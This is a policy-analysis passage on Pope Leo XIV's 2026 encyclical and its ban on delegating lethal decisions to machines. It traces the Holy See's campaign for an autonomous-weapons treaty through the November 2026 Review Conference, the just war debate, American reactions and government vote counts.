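Paragraphs 197 to 200 of the encyclical deal with weapons. Leo called for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in war, and in paragraph 198 he ruled out leaving "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines. He argued that moral judgement is more than calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He also argued that AI makes conflict faster and more impersonal, makes it easier to resort to violence, and turns defence into "threat prediction".

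Much of this came from the Holy See's earlier statements in Geneva. Leo wrote that AI reduces victims to data, much as Archbishop Jurkovič had told the expert group in 2017. He also wrote that attacking without seeing human faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict, a point similar to one in the delegation's 2015 paper.

The warning about threat prediction is newer. Software that forecasts who will attack gives a government a reason to strike first, even though the forecast is only a probability. A person could make the final decision in such a war and still be relying on little more than a machine's estimate.

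The word "irreversible" also widens the ban. A system that opened a dam or destroyed a power station without a human decision could break the rule even if nobody died at once. Read literally, the rule could also forbid a warship's automatic gun from shooting down a missile without killing anyone, although Leo probably did not intend this.

Leo then gave three criteria for judging any military use of AI. Armies must have a clear chain of responsibility when they use automated technology. People must have a "moral timeframe for making judgments", because AI can speed up military decisions until nobody has time to think. And armies must protect civilians. Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026) described the criteria as new, but two of them were familiar from the diplomats' statements and the law of war. The demand for time is the most original as a general rule, although Archbishop Tomasi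 had already asked in 2013 that drone operators have enough time to make sound decisions.

Paragraph 200 supplements these criteria for weighing particular cases with three requirements that Leo called non-negotiable. The American bishops summarise them in the USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). A human person must always be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility. Lethal force must remain under "self-aware, responsible human control", and nobody may delegate it to automated processes. Countries must together build a shared framework that restrains the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure. A "shared framework" is looser than the binding instrument the diplomats had requested, so a government could endorse it without committing itself to a treaty.

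### A drone that loses its data link

The American bishops distinguish drones that people steer remotely from autonomous weapons that search for targets by profile. A drone can turn from one into the other in flight. An operator might steer a small attack drone by video, identify an army truck parked at a crossroads and order the attack. Enemy jamming might then cut the link ninety seconds before impact. The drone's designers must have decided beforehand whether it would abandon the attack and come down on empty ground, fly on to the crossroads, lock on to the image of that truck and follow it if it moved, or search the area for anything that looked like a military vehicle.

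If the drone abandons the attack, it meets all three criteria reasonably well, although a falling warhead is never completely safe. If it searches for a new target, responsibility is hardest to trace. Somebody approved the search mode, perhaps months earlier and as a general setting, and engineers defined what counts as a military vehicle. The army could still name a responsible officer, but that officer never considered the vehicle the drone destroyed or the people in it.

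Time for judgement is a problem even for the truck that the operator picked, because a school bus might stop beside it during those ninety seconds. The operator could then call off the attack only if the link still worked. But a gunner cannot recall a shell either, so requiring human judgement up to the moment of impact would also forbid most artillery. A more workable reading is that somebody must have had enough time to judge the particular attack before it could no longer be called off. The operator had that time for the truck, but nobody had any for a vehicle that the drone found by itself.

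The two middle designs pose different risks to civilians. A drone that flies to the crossroads will hit whatever is there, even if the truck has gone. A drone that follows the truck is more likely to hit the right object, but may hit it in a crowded market. Which design is safer depends on the place and on how long the drone keeps following the truck.

The non-negotiable requirements clearly rule out the search mode, since the software would be deciding whom to attack. They probably allow the flight to the crossroads, which is no different in principle from firing a shell. The drone that follows the truck is harder to judge. One could argue that a human being made the lethal decision and the software only carried it out. One could also argue that the software must keep deciding whether the vehicle in its camera is still the same truck, and that if it makes a mistake, it has picked a new victim.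 Paragraphs 198 and 200 do not clearly settle the matter, so a treaty would have to, perhaps by limiting how far and for how long a weapon may continue without its link.

A strict answer has a military drawback. If drones must abandon an attack whenever they lose contact, a jammer is enough to defeat them, so armies that face heavy jamming have a strong reason to want drones that can finish the attack alone. The third requirement, a framework that binds everyone, is meant to solve this problem. No army can meet that requirement by itself, and a government at war may doubt that its enemy would comply.

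### "Outdated"

Paragraph 192, in which Leo wrote that just war theory "is now outdated", caused more argument than the passages on weapons. The theory had been in American headlines for weeks, which helps explain why the statement divided Catholics.

The United States had gone to war with Iran earlier in 2026, and Leo repeatedly condemned the war. Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* recounts the quarrel that followed. President Trump called the pope "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy". On 14 April Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, cited more than a thousand years of just war theory and said that the pope should "be careful" when discussing theology. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, also invoked the doctrine. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Leo did not mention Vance's remark to reporters on his flight to Cameroon, but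 talked about St Augustine, the founder of the just war tradition and the inspiration of Leo's religious order. Bishop James Massa, who chaired the American bishops' committee on doctrine, answered that the tradition allows a nation to take up arms only in self-defence, once all peace efforts have failed.

Massa had the stronger argument in this exchange. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, keeps just war theory's usual conditions of last resort, likely success and proportionate harm, and requires that the aggressor's damage be lasting, grave and certain. The Just Security essay applied these conditions to Iran and concluded that the war failed them, partly because it began during negotiations and rested on speculative future threats.

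Six weeks before the encyclical appeared, just war theory was the American bishops' main argument against the war. When Leo then called the theory outdated, he seemed to give up his own side's best argument. He wrote that people had "all too often" used it to justify any kind of war, and that humanity now had better tools, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness. He added that this was "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

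Neither reason shows that the theory itself is wrong. Politicians also misuse international law, and the usual response is to apply it properly. The theory already requires governments to try diplomacy first, since war must be a last resort. Under the exception for self-defence, a country still needs to know when an attack is serious enough to justify force, how much force it may use and whom it may not kill, and those questions make up most of just war theory. The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026), by Tobias Winright and four co-authors, similarly argues that calling the theory outdated does not excuse Catholics from asking when strict self-defence permits armed force.

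Anna Rowlands, a theologian at Durham University, defended the paragraph in an interview with Catholic News Service. She said the Church had not rejected the just war tradition, and that Leo had recently drawn on it to argue that the Iran war did not meet its criteria. In her view, recent popes had thought the theory was too easily used to rush into war. She thought Leo wanted "almost just war theory plus", which would keep the old conditions and add new ones for an age of fast, impersonal weapons.

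Her reading fits the text better than the idea that Leo had become a pacifist. He kept the right of self-defence and presented his judgement as something to "reaffirm", not as a new doctrine. Francis had already written in 2020 that it was very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war. But "outdated" was a poor word for this position, because readers naturally take it to mean that the conditions no longer apply.

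### Whether the case against the weapons needs the theory

Two months earlier, fourteen Catholic scholars had argued against autonomous weapons in an American court, basing their case directly on just war theory. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026.

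The scholars announced their support for the company on 13 March, according to The Boston Pilot's *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. They submitted their brief to the federal appeals court in Washington three days later. They spoke for themselves, not for the Church, although one of the four main contributors, Joseph Vukov, belonged to an AI research group at one of the Vatican departments that had issued *Antiqua et nova*. Another, Charles Camosy, told Crux (2026) that "war is a human activity".

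In the brief, the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) argued that a violent act in war is justified only if a human being has judged, for that act, that the force is proportionate and spares non-combatants. Such judgements are prudential, they wrote, and "not mere pattern matching". A weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight therefore fails these conditions by definition, however well it works. They noted that their objection was stronger than Anthropic's. The company opposed such weapons because it considered current systems not reliable enough, an objection that better engineering could remove.

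The argument depends on how specific the judgement must be. A commander who orders an artillery barrage makes one judgement for hundreds of shells, and a defender of autonomous weapons can claim the same for one launch. The scholars would have to show why a single judgement can cover the barrage but not the launch, perhaps because the artillery commander knows roughly where the shells will land.

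If Leo had declared the whole of just war theory obsolete, this argument would have lost its main premise. The scholars had other reasons, including the danger that such weapons obscure responsibility and leave no time for human involvement, but they regarded these as less authoritative. Leo's own ban would still have stood, because he based it on conscience and on recognising the other as a person, both of which people can accept without knowing or accepting just war theory.

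Some of Leo's supporting arguments rely on conditions from just war theory. Making war easier is wrong because war should be a last resort, as the two Vatican departments argued in 2025. Turning defence into prediction is wrong because a defender should respond to an attack that is certain. The duty to protect civilians is the theory's oldest rule on conduct. But a strict doctrine of self-defence, which Leo kept, contains all of these conditions, so the case against the weapons can rely on them without naming the theory.

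The quarrel matters even less in Geneva, because international humanitarian law already binds the governments there and papal diplomats can cite it without mentioning Augustine. The risk is that if the pope objects to nearly all war, a general may conclude that the pope would oppose any new weapon and that his particular objections to autonomous weapons need no answer.

### American reactions

The American bishops' short guidance on the encyclical explains the three requirements and calls autonomous weapons "a grave development of military technology". It acknowledges that reducing the danger to soldiers is "a laudable goal", but warns that removing human agency makes war seem cheaper than it is and so makes leaders more willing to start one. In a letter of June 2025, the bishops had already called human control over any weapon system essential, as the fourteen scholars pointed out to the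 court.

In 1983 the bishops had questioned officials, published drafts and judged weapons by name. The 2026 guidance does not judge any American programme, call for action by Congress or the Pentagon, or advise Catholics who build or operate autonomous weapons.

Craig Douglas Albert is a Catholic who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) wrote that he received the encyclical with deep reverence but did not think just war theory was necessarily outdated. He accepted that governments have better tools than war for settling conflicts, but as a self-described realist he held that democratic societies must be ready to use AI responsibly in war to protect the human dignity that Leo was defending. He wanted the United States to keep developing military AI, with much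 stronger guardrails.

Albert and Leo may be closer than this suggests. AI that detects incoming missiles or plans supply routes need not make lethal decisions, so developing it would break none of Leo's requirements. They would disagree if an enemy won battles with weapons that kill without human approval. Albert's reasoning gives a democracy grounds to field such weapons too, but Leo's ban makes no exception when a rival ignores it. American officials and bishops had the same disagreement over nuclear weapons in 1983, and Leo's answer, like the bishops', is partly to ask all sides to stop together.

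The administration had attacked the pope's statements on Iran, but it did not attack the encyclical. The day after publication, Vance told NBC News that he had read only "bits and pieces" but that they sounded "very profound", according to America Magazine (2026). He approved of the paragraph on just war, saying that new technologies had changed warfare, "so you have to update 'just war' doctrine", and that he thought the pope was trying to do that.

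The word "update" changes the meaning considerably. Leo wanted governments to stop using the theory to justify war. Vance, who as vice president had cited it in support of a war, could now say that the pope agreed it needed revising, without himself accepting any new limit. In these remarks he did not address the ban on entrusting lethal decisions to machines, the part of the encyclical that would have constrained the Pentagon.

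The Pentagon was moving in the opposite direction before the encyclical appeared. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the armed forces that they "must more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into their planning, tactics and experiments. Leo presented his encyclical alongside a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026), while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Officials could therefore easily see him as taking the company's side in a contract dispute.

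The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations in that dispute, and the courts divided over them. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. The question before the court was what the law allowed the Pentagon to do, so the scholars' moral argument would not have decided the case even if the judges had fully accepted it.

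## The Review Conference of November 2026

Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical in May 2026, less than four months before the Group of Governmental Experts had to finish its report on autonomous weapons. The report would go to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, where the parties would decide whether to negotiate a treaty. In 2024 the Holy See had backed the UN Secretary-General's call to conclude a treaty by 2026 prohibiting autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight. In May 2025 it repeated in New York that it "strongly supports" a binding prohibition (Holy See, 2025).

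### The experts' report of September

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The following week its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, contains his summary and governments' first reactions.

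The main result was a set of "elements" for a future instrument. One is a characterisation of autonomous weapons. The American delegate said this had "long eluded" the group and praised the text for explaining in "a flexible and clear way" what distinguishes these weapons from others. Italy considered it broad enough to refine in later negotiations, so governments can still argue over whether it covers borderline systems such as a warship's automatic gun. Other elements affirm that international humanitarian law applies, prohibit some weapons and regulate others, require that people can understand a weapon's likely effects, and deal with accountability.

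The element closest to the Holy See's concerns requires control and human judgement. In den Bosch said its purpose was to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and the American delegate described it in the same way. The Holy See's diplomats, by contrast, had argued since 2014 that a person must decide even if software could make a weapon obey the law. If control exists only to keep attacks lawful, a government whose weapons reliably obey the law with little control can argue that they need no more. Italy also noted that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", which could cover a commander who set the weapon's limits before launch and never saw the target.

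Ethics seems to have dropped out. Panama regretted that the report lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. In den Bosch's summary mentions neither ethics nor dignity. Seven years earlier, the introduction to the eleven guiding principles had at least named "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide to the group's work.

Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) blames those two governments for weakening the report. France listed issues that still needed work, including how to review weapons after modification and how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission. The second issue had worried the Holy See since 2016.

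### Leo's appeal of 30 October

Eight weeks after the experts finished, Leo directly encouraged the governments meeting in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. He said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". "Oversight" is looser than the "control" he had required in the encyclical, since a person can oversee a process without directing it. He probably wanted a word that would also suit decisions about freedom, such as those of courts. He also opposed giving machines legal personhood, because people who suffer harm would then confront "a faceless entity". Archbishop Jurkovič had made much the same point to the expert group in 2017.

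Little in the appeal was new to the delegates. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had called the conference "the clearest path available" to a binding instrument, in a joint text published by the ICRC. They warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Leo's appeal could not have affected the UN vote on autonomous weapons, which took place on 29 October, the day before he spoke.

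A government could also easily claim to have met Leo's request by accepting further talks and describing them as a concrete step towards a ban, but his diplomats asked for much more.

### The Holy See's working paper

The Holy See set out its requests in a working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, dated 19 November according to Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*. That was the fourth day of a five-day conference, and the wording of the mandate was already in dispute. Delegates may have seen the text earlier, though, because the dates on such papers can be late. A joint paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to the parties' annual meeting of 12 to 14 November 2025 is dated 26 November.

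The paper has an introduction and three sections, on human dignity, "effective and self-aware human agency" and the way forward, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Holy See started from the experts' September report and argued that governments should now turn what they had learned into a concrete framework, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

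The argument about dignity largely repeats the encyclical and the delegation's older statements on why no machine can exercise moral judgement. The Holy See added that peacekeeping and reconstruction depend on how the two sides fought. This resembles the Buddhist leader Daisaku Ikeda's argument that remorse after a war helps former enemies make peace.

On human agency, the Holy See argued that handing lethal decisions to AI separates the people in charge from the human cost of war. It also warned that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause a rapid escalation that nobody controls. For example, one side's drones might shift position to avoid jamming, and the other side's software might classify the movement as the start of an attack and fire. The first side's software would then detect a real attack and return fire. Each program may have worked as designed,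 and the officers on both sides may learn of the exchange only afterwards.

This was probably the paper's best argument for persuading the governments least interested in a treaty, because it appeals to their own safety and requires no view about the soul or conscience. But it supports only part of what the Holy See asked for. Two navies' anti-missile systems could set off such an exchange without either aiming at a person, so a ban on targeting people would not prevent it. Limits on how long a weapon may act alone, or a way for commanders to halt it, would help more.

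In the last section, the Holy See again called for a moratorium on the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons, and for a binding instrument to follow. The instrument would prohibit weapons that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", and would regulate the rest.

The first prohibition improves greatly on the Holy See's earlier attempts to draw a line. An inspector can examine whether a weapon's software searches for people or only for vehicles, ships and missiles, but cannot easily measure whether supervision is "meaningful", one of the three adjectives the delegation used in 2021. The Red Cross had already recommended the same prohibition in 2021, and the interfaith campaigners had adopted it in 2023.

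But a ban limited to weapons that target human beings is narrower than the argument behind it. A weapon that searches for tanks does not target human beings as campaigners usually use the phrase, yet a tank has three or four people inside. If the wrong is being killed without anyone recognising that a human life is at stake, the crew suffers it as much as an infantryman does. The Holy See could answer that the rules for the regulated weapons would also have to keep lethal decisions under human control. The second tier would then be almost as strict as a ban, and governments that supported the two-tier approach to keep their anti-tank weapons would object.

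The prohibition based on accidental casualties goes beyond international humanitarian law, which forbids accidental harm to civilians only when it is disproportionate. Taken literally, the Holy See's wording would allow no expected accidental deaths, whatever the military gain. An autonomous weapon could then operate at sea, in the air or over an empty stretch of front, but not near a village. Some military planners might accept such a limit, since several governments have discussed restricting these weapons by place. Planners would be less likely to accept that a missile with a human operator may cause some accidental deaths while an autonomous one may cause none.

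The moratorium was broader than the ban that would replace it, because it also covered lethal autonomous weapons that the later instrument would only regulate. Such a halt gives governments that want the weapons a reason to finish negotiating, since only a treaty would let them resume. For the same reason, they had a strong incentive to refuse the moratorium.

Finally, the Holy See revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation for artificial intelligence. Monsignor Putzer presented it then as a way to protect every country's right to share in peaceful technology. InfoVaticana describes the new version as a body to supervise the development of these systems, which would make it more like a nuclear inspectorate. Leo had prepared for this in October by calling for "shared standards, independent oversight, and clear mechanisms of accountability".

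The paper avoided the dispute over just war theory. That same week Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia, said that the pope considered the theory outdated. InfoVaticana notes that the paper keeps to international humanitarian law and does not question the legitimacy of armed defence. Avoiding the dispute was sensible, because nothing in the paper would then sound like pacifism to a general in Geneva.

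### What the other governments wanted

The United States and Russia both wanted the talks to continue, but neither wanted them to end in a treaty. The United States proposed five years of work towards a nonbinding text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). In September its delegate had asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The delegate also proposed that governments voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons, arguing that this would build confidence and keep the group up to date with the technology. This was a serious programme of work, but it would have placed no new limits on governments in the meantime.

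Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, since international humanitarian law already applied in full. He also thought autonomous weapons could greatly reduce harm to civilians. Yet he called human control "an important element" in complying with the law, and wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Russia evidently accepts human control, the Holy See's central phrase, but rejects almost everything the Holy See means by it.

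India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising the technology. China said only that it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. The British delegate prioritised preserving the September consensus and did not ask for treaty negotiations. France said the new mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but it was ready to accept whatever could win consensus. With Belgium, Germany and Singapore, it had also submitted a paper that pointed to Article 8 of the Convention, under which a majority can call a conference. Panama thought this option worth exploring, and using it would at least have started negotiations despite the objections of a few states.

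Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that dealt with autonomous weapons and put forward the main proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted one, according to Jurist. In June, the ICRC (2026) had published a paper asking states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

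South Africa also wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but cautioned against moving the subject out of the Convention. South Korea, Japan and India wanted to keep it there too. Supporters of a treaty therefore could not credibly threaten to take the talks elsewhere together, as Norway had done with cluster munitions in 2006.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

A year before the conference, it was apparently hard to find a delegation willing to preside, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025). The Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually took the post. On the opening day, 16 November, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Because of this dispute, the parties never carried out the full review of the Convention they had come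 for. Delegates worked out the mandate in closed meetings that included the Holy See but not PAX or the World Council of Churches.

Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, has given the most detailed account of the bargaining. Early in the week a clear majority backed the chair's proposal, and a dozen states wanted negotiations to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the main parts of the text were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words not yet agreed. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and to write an "instrument or instruments" instead of a protocol. Others wanted the text mainly to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

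On Friday afternoon the delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term that few of them understood, since the Convention is itself a framework. Over the following hours the supporters of a treaty gave way repeatedly, and the proposal became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text would still have required the expert group to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

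Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". According to talk in the corridors, its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

The parties gave the group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus, with meetings in March and August 2027. They will decide after the drafting ends, on the group's recommendation, whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. One government can therefore block the project at two points, first in the group and again when the parties decide the instrument's legal form.

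The mandate is still stronger than the ones before it. In 2021 the parties told the group to elaborate "possible measures". The 2023 mandate, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) meeting report, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". Now the group must draft the instrument itself. But the new mandate returns to the 2021 verb, "elaborate", and no party has promised to accept a draft that contains even one prohibition.

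Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision would delay a prohibition on autonomous weapons that attack people.

### Request and result

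| The Holy See asked for | The parties decided |
|---|---|
| A moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons | No moratorium |
| A ban on systems that target people or can be expected to cause accidental casualties | No ban, and no mention of "prohibitions and restrictions" in the mandate |
| Regulation of the remaining systems | Nothing yet; the expert group may propose rules in 2027 and 2028 |
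| A legally binding instrument | An instrument whose legal form they will settle after the drafting |
| An international organisation for artificial intelligence | No such organisation |

The September elements only partly meet the Holy See's demand for "effective, self-aware" human control. They require control and human judgement, which gives the expert group something to build on, but they are based on compliance with the law. "Self-aware" control also requires an officer who knows what the decision means for the people under attack.

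The Holy See gained least on its specific requests. The only gain it can point to is that the group will now draft a text, which France, Switzerland and many others had also wanted. Supporters of a treaty gave up their stronger wording in stages, and nothing in Løvold's account suggests that the Holy See's paper affected any of these concessions. The 2026 deadline that the Holy See had endorsed passed without even a decision to negotiate.

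The Holy See could have objected to the final text but evidently did not, since the parties adopted it by consensus. It had also accepted weak mandates in 2006 and 2021. There was some case for refusing this time. In September, Panama had doubted the value of another group without a mandate to negotiate and suggested cutting its meetings to at most five days a year. But an objection would probably have left governments with no talks on the subject, and the Holy See's small delegation would have taken the blame for a failure that Russia and the United States had done most to cause.

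### Absent from the joint papers

Governments that want a treaty submit joint papers to show how many they are. Brazil led the most important of these before the conference, in November 2025. Its 42 sponsors said that the chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to start. The sponsors included France, Germany, Italy, Pakistan and Palestine, but not the Holy See or Britain. Two observer states, Kiribati and Thailand, associated themselves with the paper.

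The Holy See was also not among the seven states that led the campaign for a protocol in November 2026. It is unclear whether it was among the dozen that wanted a one-year deadline, because Løvold does not name them. The seven included four of the five countries with which the Holy See had proposed negotiations on cluster munitions in 2006, but this time it submitted its own paper.

The reason is uncertain. The Holy See does not avoid joint papers on principle, as its record on cluster munitions shows. It also had no obvious objection to the chair's draft, since Archbishop Balestrero had welcomed parts of it in 2024 and supported its two-tier structure. The delegation may not have wanted to call a text sufficient when it included so little on ethics, or it may have preferred to make its whole argument in a paper that no group of 42 governments would have signed. Writing alone let the Holy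 See ask for a moratorium and for a ban based on accidental casualties, but other governments then had no need to bargain with it over either.

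## Whether governments changed their positions

Governments' positions are better evidence of religious influence than the weak mandate of November 2026, because a single objector can block a text under consensus. Many more governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons now than in 2014, and the Holy See has asked for one for most of that time. But a government that changed its position because the Holy See asked is much harder to find.

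### How many governments want a treaty

Pakistan was the first government to call for a ban, on 30 May 2013. Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See followed on 13 May 2014 and Cuba three days later, according to the chronology in Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020). Nine governments supported a ban at the end of 2015, 19 a year later and 30 by the end of 2019. These counts depend on some judgement, because campaigners counted the Holy See from 2014, a year before it explicitly asked for a prohibition, and included China, which wanted to ban the weapons' use but not their development or production.

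Later totals are much higher. By December 2021, 66 states, and then New Zealand, had called for a new binding instrument, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions, lists 129 countries in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided as of April 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) gives a total of 130 countries in favour in May 2026.

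Part of the rise comes from a change in what was counted. The 2020 list covered governments that wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, while the later totals cover support for any binding instrument, including one that would mostly regulate them. The campaigners also noted in 2020 that the Non-Aligned Movement, with 125 members, had been calling for a ban since 2018, but they counted only members that had made their own statements. If they had counted the whole group, their total would already have been close to today's.

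Four different numbers were in circulation by the time of the Review Conference.

| Number of states | What a government had done | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument | September 2026 |
| 76 | Supported negotiations on the basis of the expert group's draft | September 2026 |
| 163 | Voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee | October 2026 |
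| 98 | Supported a binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, at the Review Conference | November 2026 |

The figures of 130 and 76 come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 130 includes countries outside the Convention, which has 128 parties, and those countries have no say in its decisions. Of the 76, 70 were parties. That is a majority, and Stop Killer Robots had pointed out in August, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), that 65 parties were enough to have a negotiating conference called under Article 8. But parties willing to negotiate may not be willing to outvote Russia and the United States, and some of the 76 had never explicitly supported a binding instrument.

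Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from halfway through the conference. It covers one meeting, whereas the September figure covered every statement since the campaign's monitoring began, so the drop of 32 does not mean that 32 governments had changed their minds. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) simplified the figure further, reporting that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban, although many of them wanted to ban only some of the weapons.

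The 163 votes reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* are the weakest evidence of support for a treaty. The previous year's resolution asked the Convention's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticized it for not calling for negotiations to begin. Opponents of a treaty could accept that wording. Of the 12 countries that opposed a binding instrument in April 2025, five voted against the resolution that December and Poland abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The other six, including Britain, India and Japan, neither opposed it nor abstained.

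Small changes in these votes mean little. The 2025 resolution won 156 votes in committee on 6 November and 164 in the full Assembly a few weeks later, presumably because more delegations were present. The committee totals for 2024, 2025 and 2026 were 161, 156 and 163.

Counting governments for and against a treaty also leaves out much of their thinking. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, found that governments weigh subtler considerations in private than they express in the talks, so the debate can falsely appear to be only about whether to negotiate a treaty.

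The counts allow a rough test of whether Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 persuaded any governments. General support for a binding instrument stood at 130 states both that month and in September. Support for negotiating on the expert group's draft rose from 46 states at the end of 2025 to 76, but 26 of the 30 new supporters had declared their position in March, before the encyclical. The other four joined in the summer by endorsing a joint statement that Brazil had been promoting for a year.

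### Catholic-majority countries and the rest

If shared religion gives the Holy See influence, Catholic-majority countries should have backed its request for a ban more often than other countries. The 2020 list allows a comparison because it includes both the supporters and the 96 states that had spoken publicly on the subject. Adding Namibia, which is listed only as a supporter, and excluding the Holy See leaves 96 countries. Catholics are a majority in 33 of them, or were until recently.

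| Countries that had spoken by March 2020 | Number | Wanted a ban | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic-majority | 33 | 16 | 48% |
| All others | 63 | 13 | 21% |
| Catholic-majority, in Latin America | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| Catholic-majority, elsewhere | 17 | 1 | 6% |

Catholic-majority countries were more than twice as likely as other countries to want a ban. But all the Catholic-majority supporters except Austria were in Latin America, where only Honduras had not joined them. Outside Latin America, Catholic-majority countries were less likely than other countries to want a ban.

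The classification is debatable for El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua and Cuba, where Catholics now make up about half the population or less. Moving those five countries into the other group narrows the gap, with shares of 43% and 25%.

Alliances explain much of the pattern in governments' positions. None of the 27 NATO members that had spoken on the issue by March 2020 wanted a ban, though 12 of them, including Italy, Spain, Portugal and Poland, had Catholic majorities. Arms production explains the opposition even better. In a 2020 survey, Human Rights Watch named eight countries that were investing in autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain, the United States, Australia and Turkey. Campaigners listed all of them except China as firm opponents of a treaty, and the ban China supported exempted development and production.

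Latin American governments had few such weapons to protect, no nuclear ally to satisfy, and a long habit of acting together on disarmament. Every Latin American country in the comparison had a Catholic majority, so the list cannot show whether religion also mattered. The members of the Caribbean Community, which are mostly Protestant, offer a partial check. In September 2023 they declared that they would work for a binding instrument banning autonomous weapons aimed at people. In 2018 the African Group had asked for a ban on weapons outside human control. Governments that buy weapons rather than develop them tend to want rules, whatever their people's religion.

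By 2025, Catholic-majority countries were at least as common among those withholding support as among UN members generally. Thirteen countries opposed the December resolution or abstained, and four of them (Argentina, Burundi, Nicaragua and Poland) have or recently had Catholic majorities. Such countries make up roughly a quarter of the UN.

### Five governments

Italy moved towards what the Holy See wanted, but it began doing so before Francis made his appeal to the G7 in Italy in 2024. The Italian government was not among those asking for a ban in 2020. It co-sponsored the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to Atlas of Wars, and in September 2025 Italy's Foreign Ministry (2025) described developing "norms towards an Additional Protocol" to the Convention as a core part of Italy's position. Italy has also told the UN that the Convention is "by far the most suitable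 forum", but Russia can block a treaty there.

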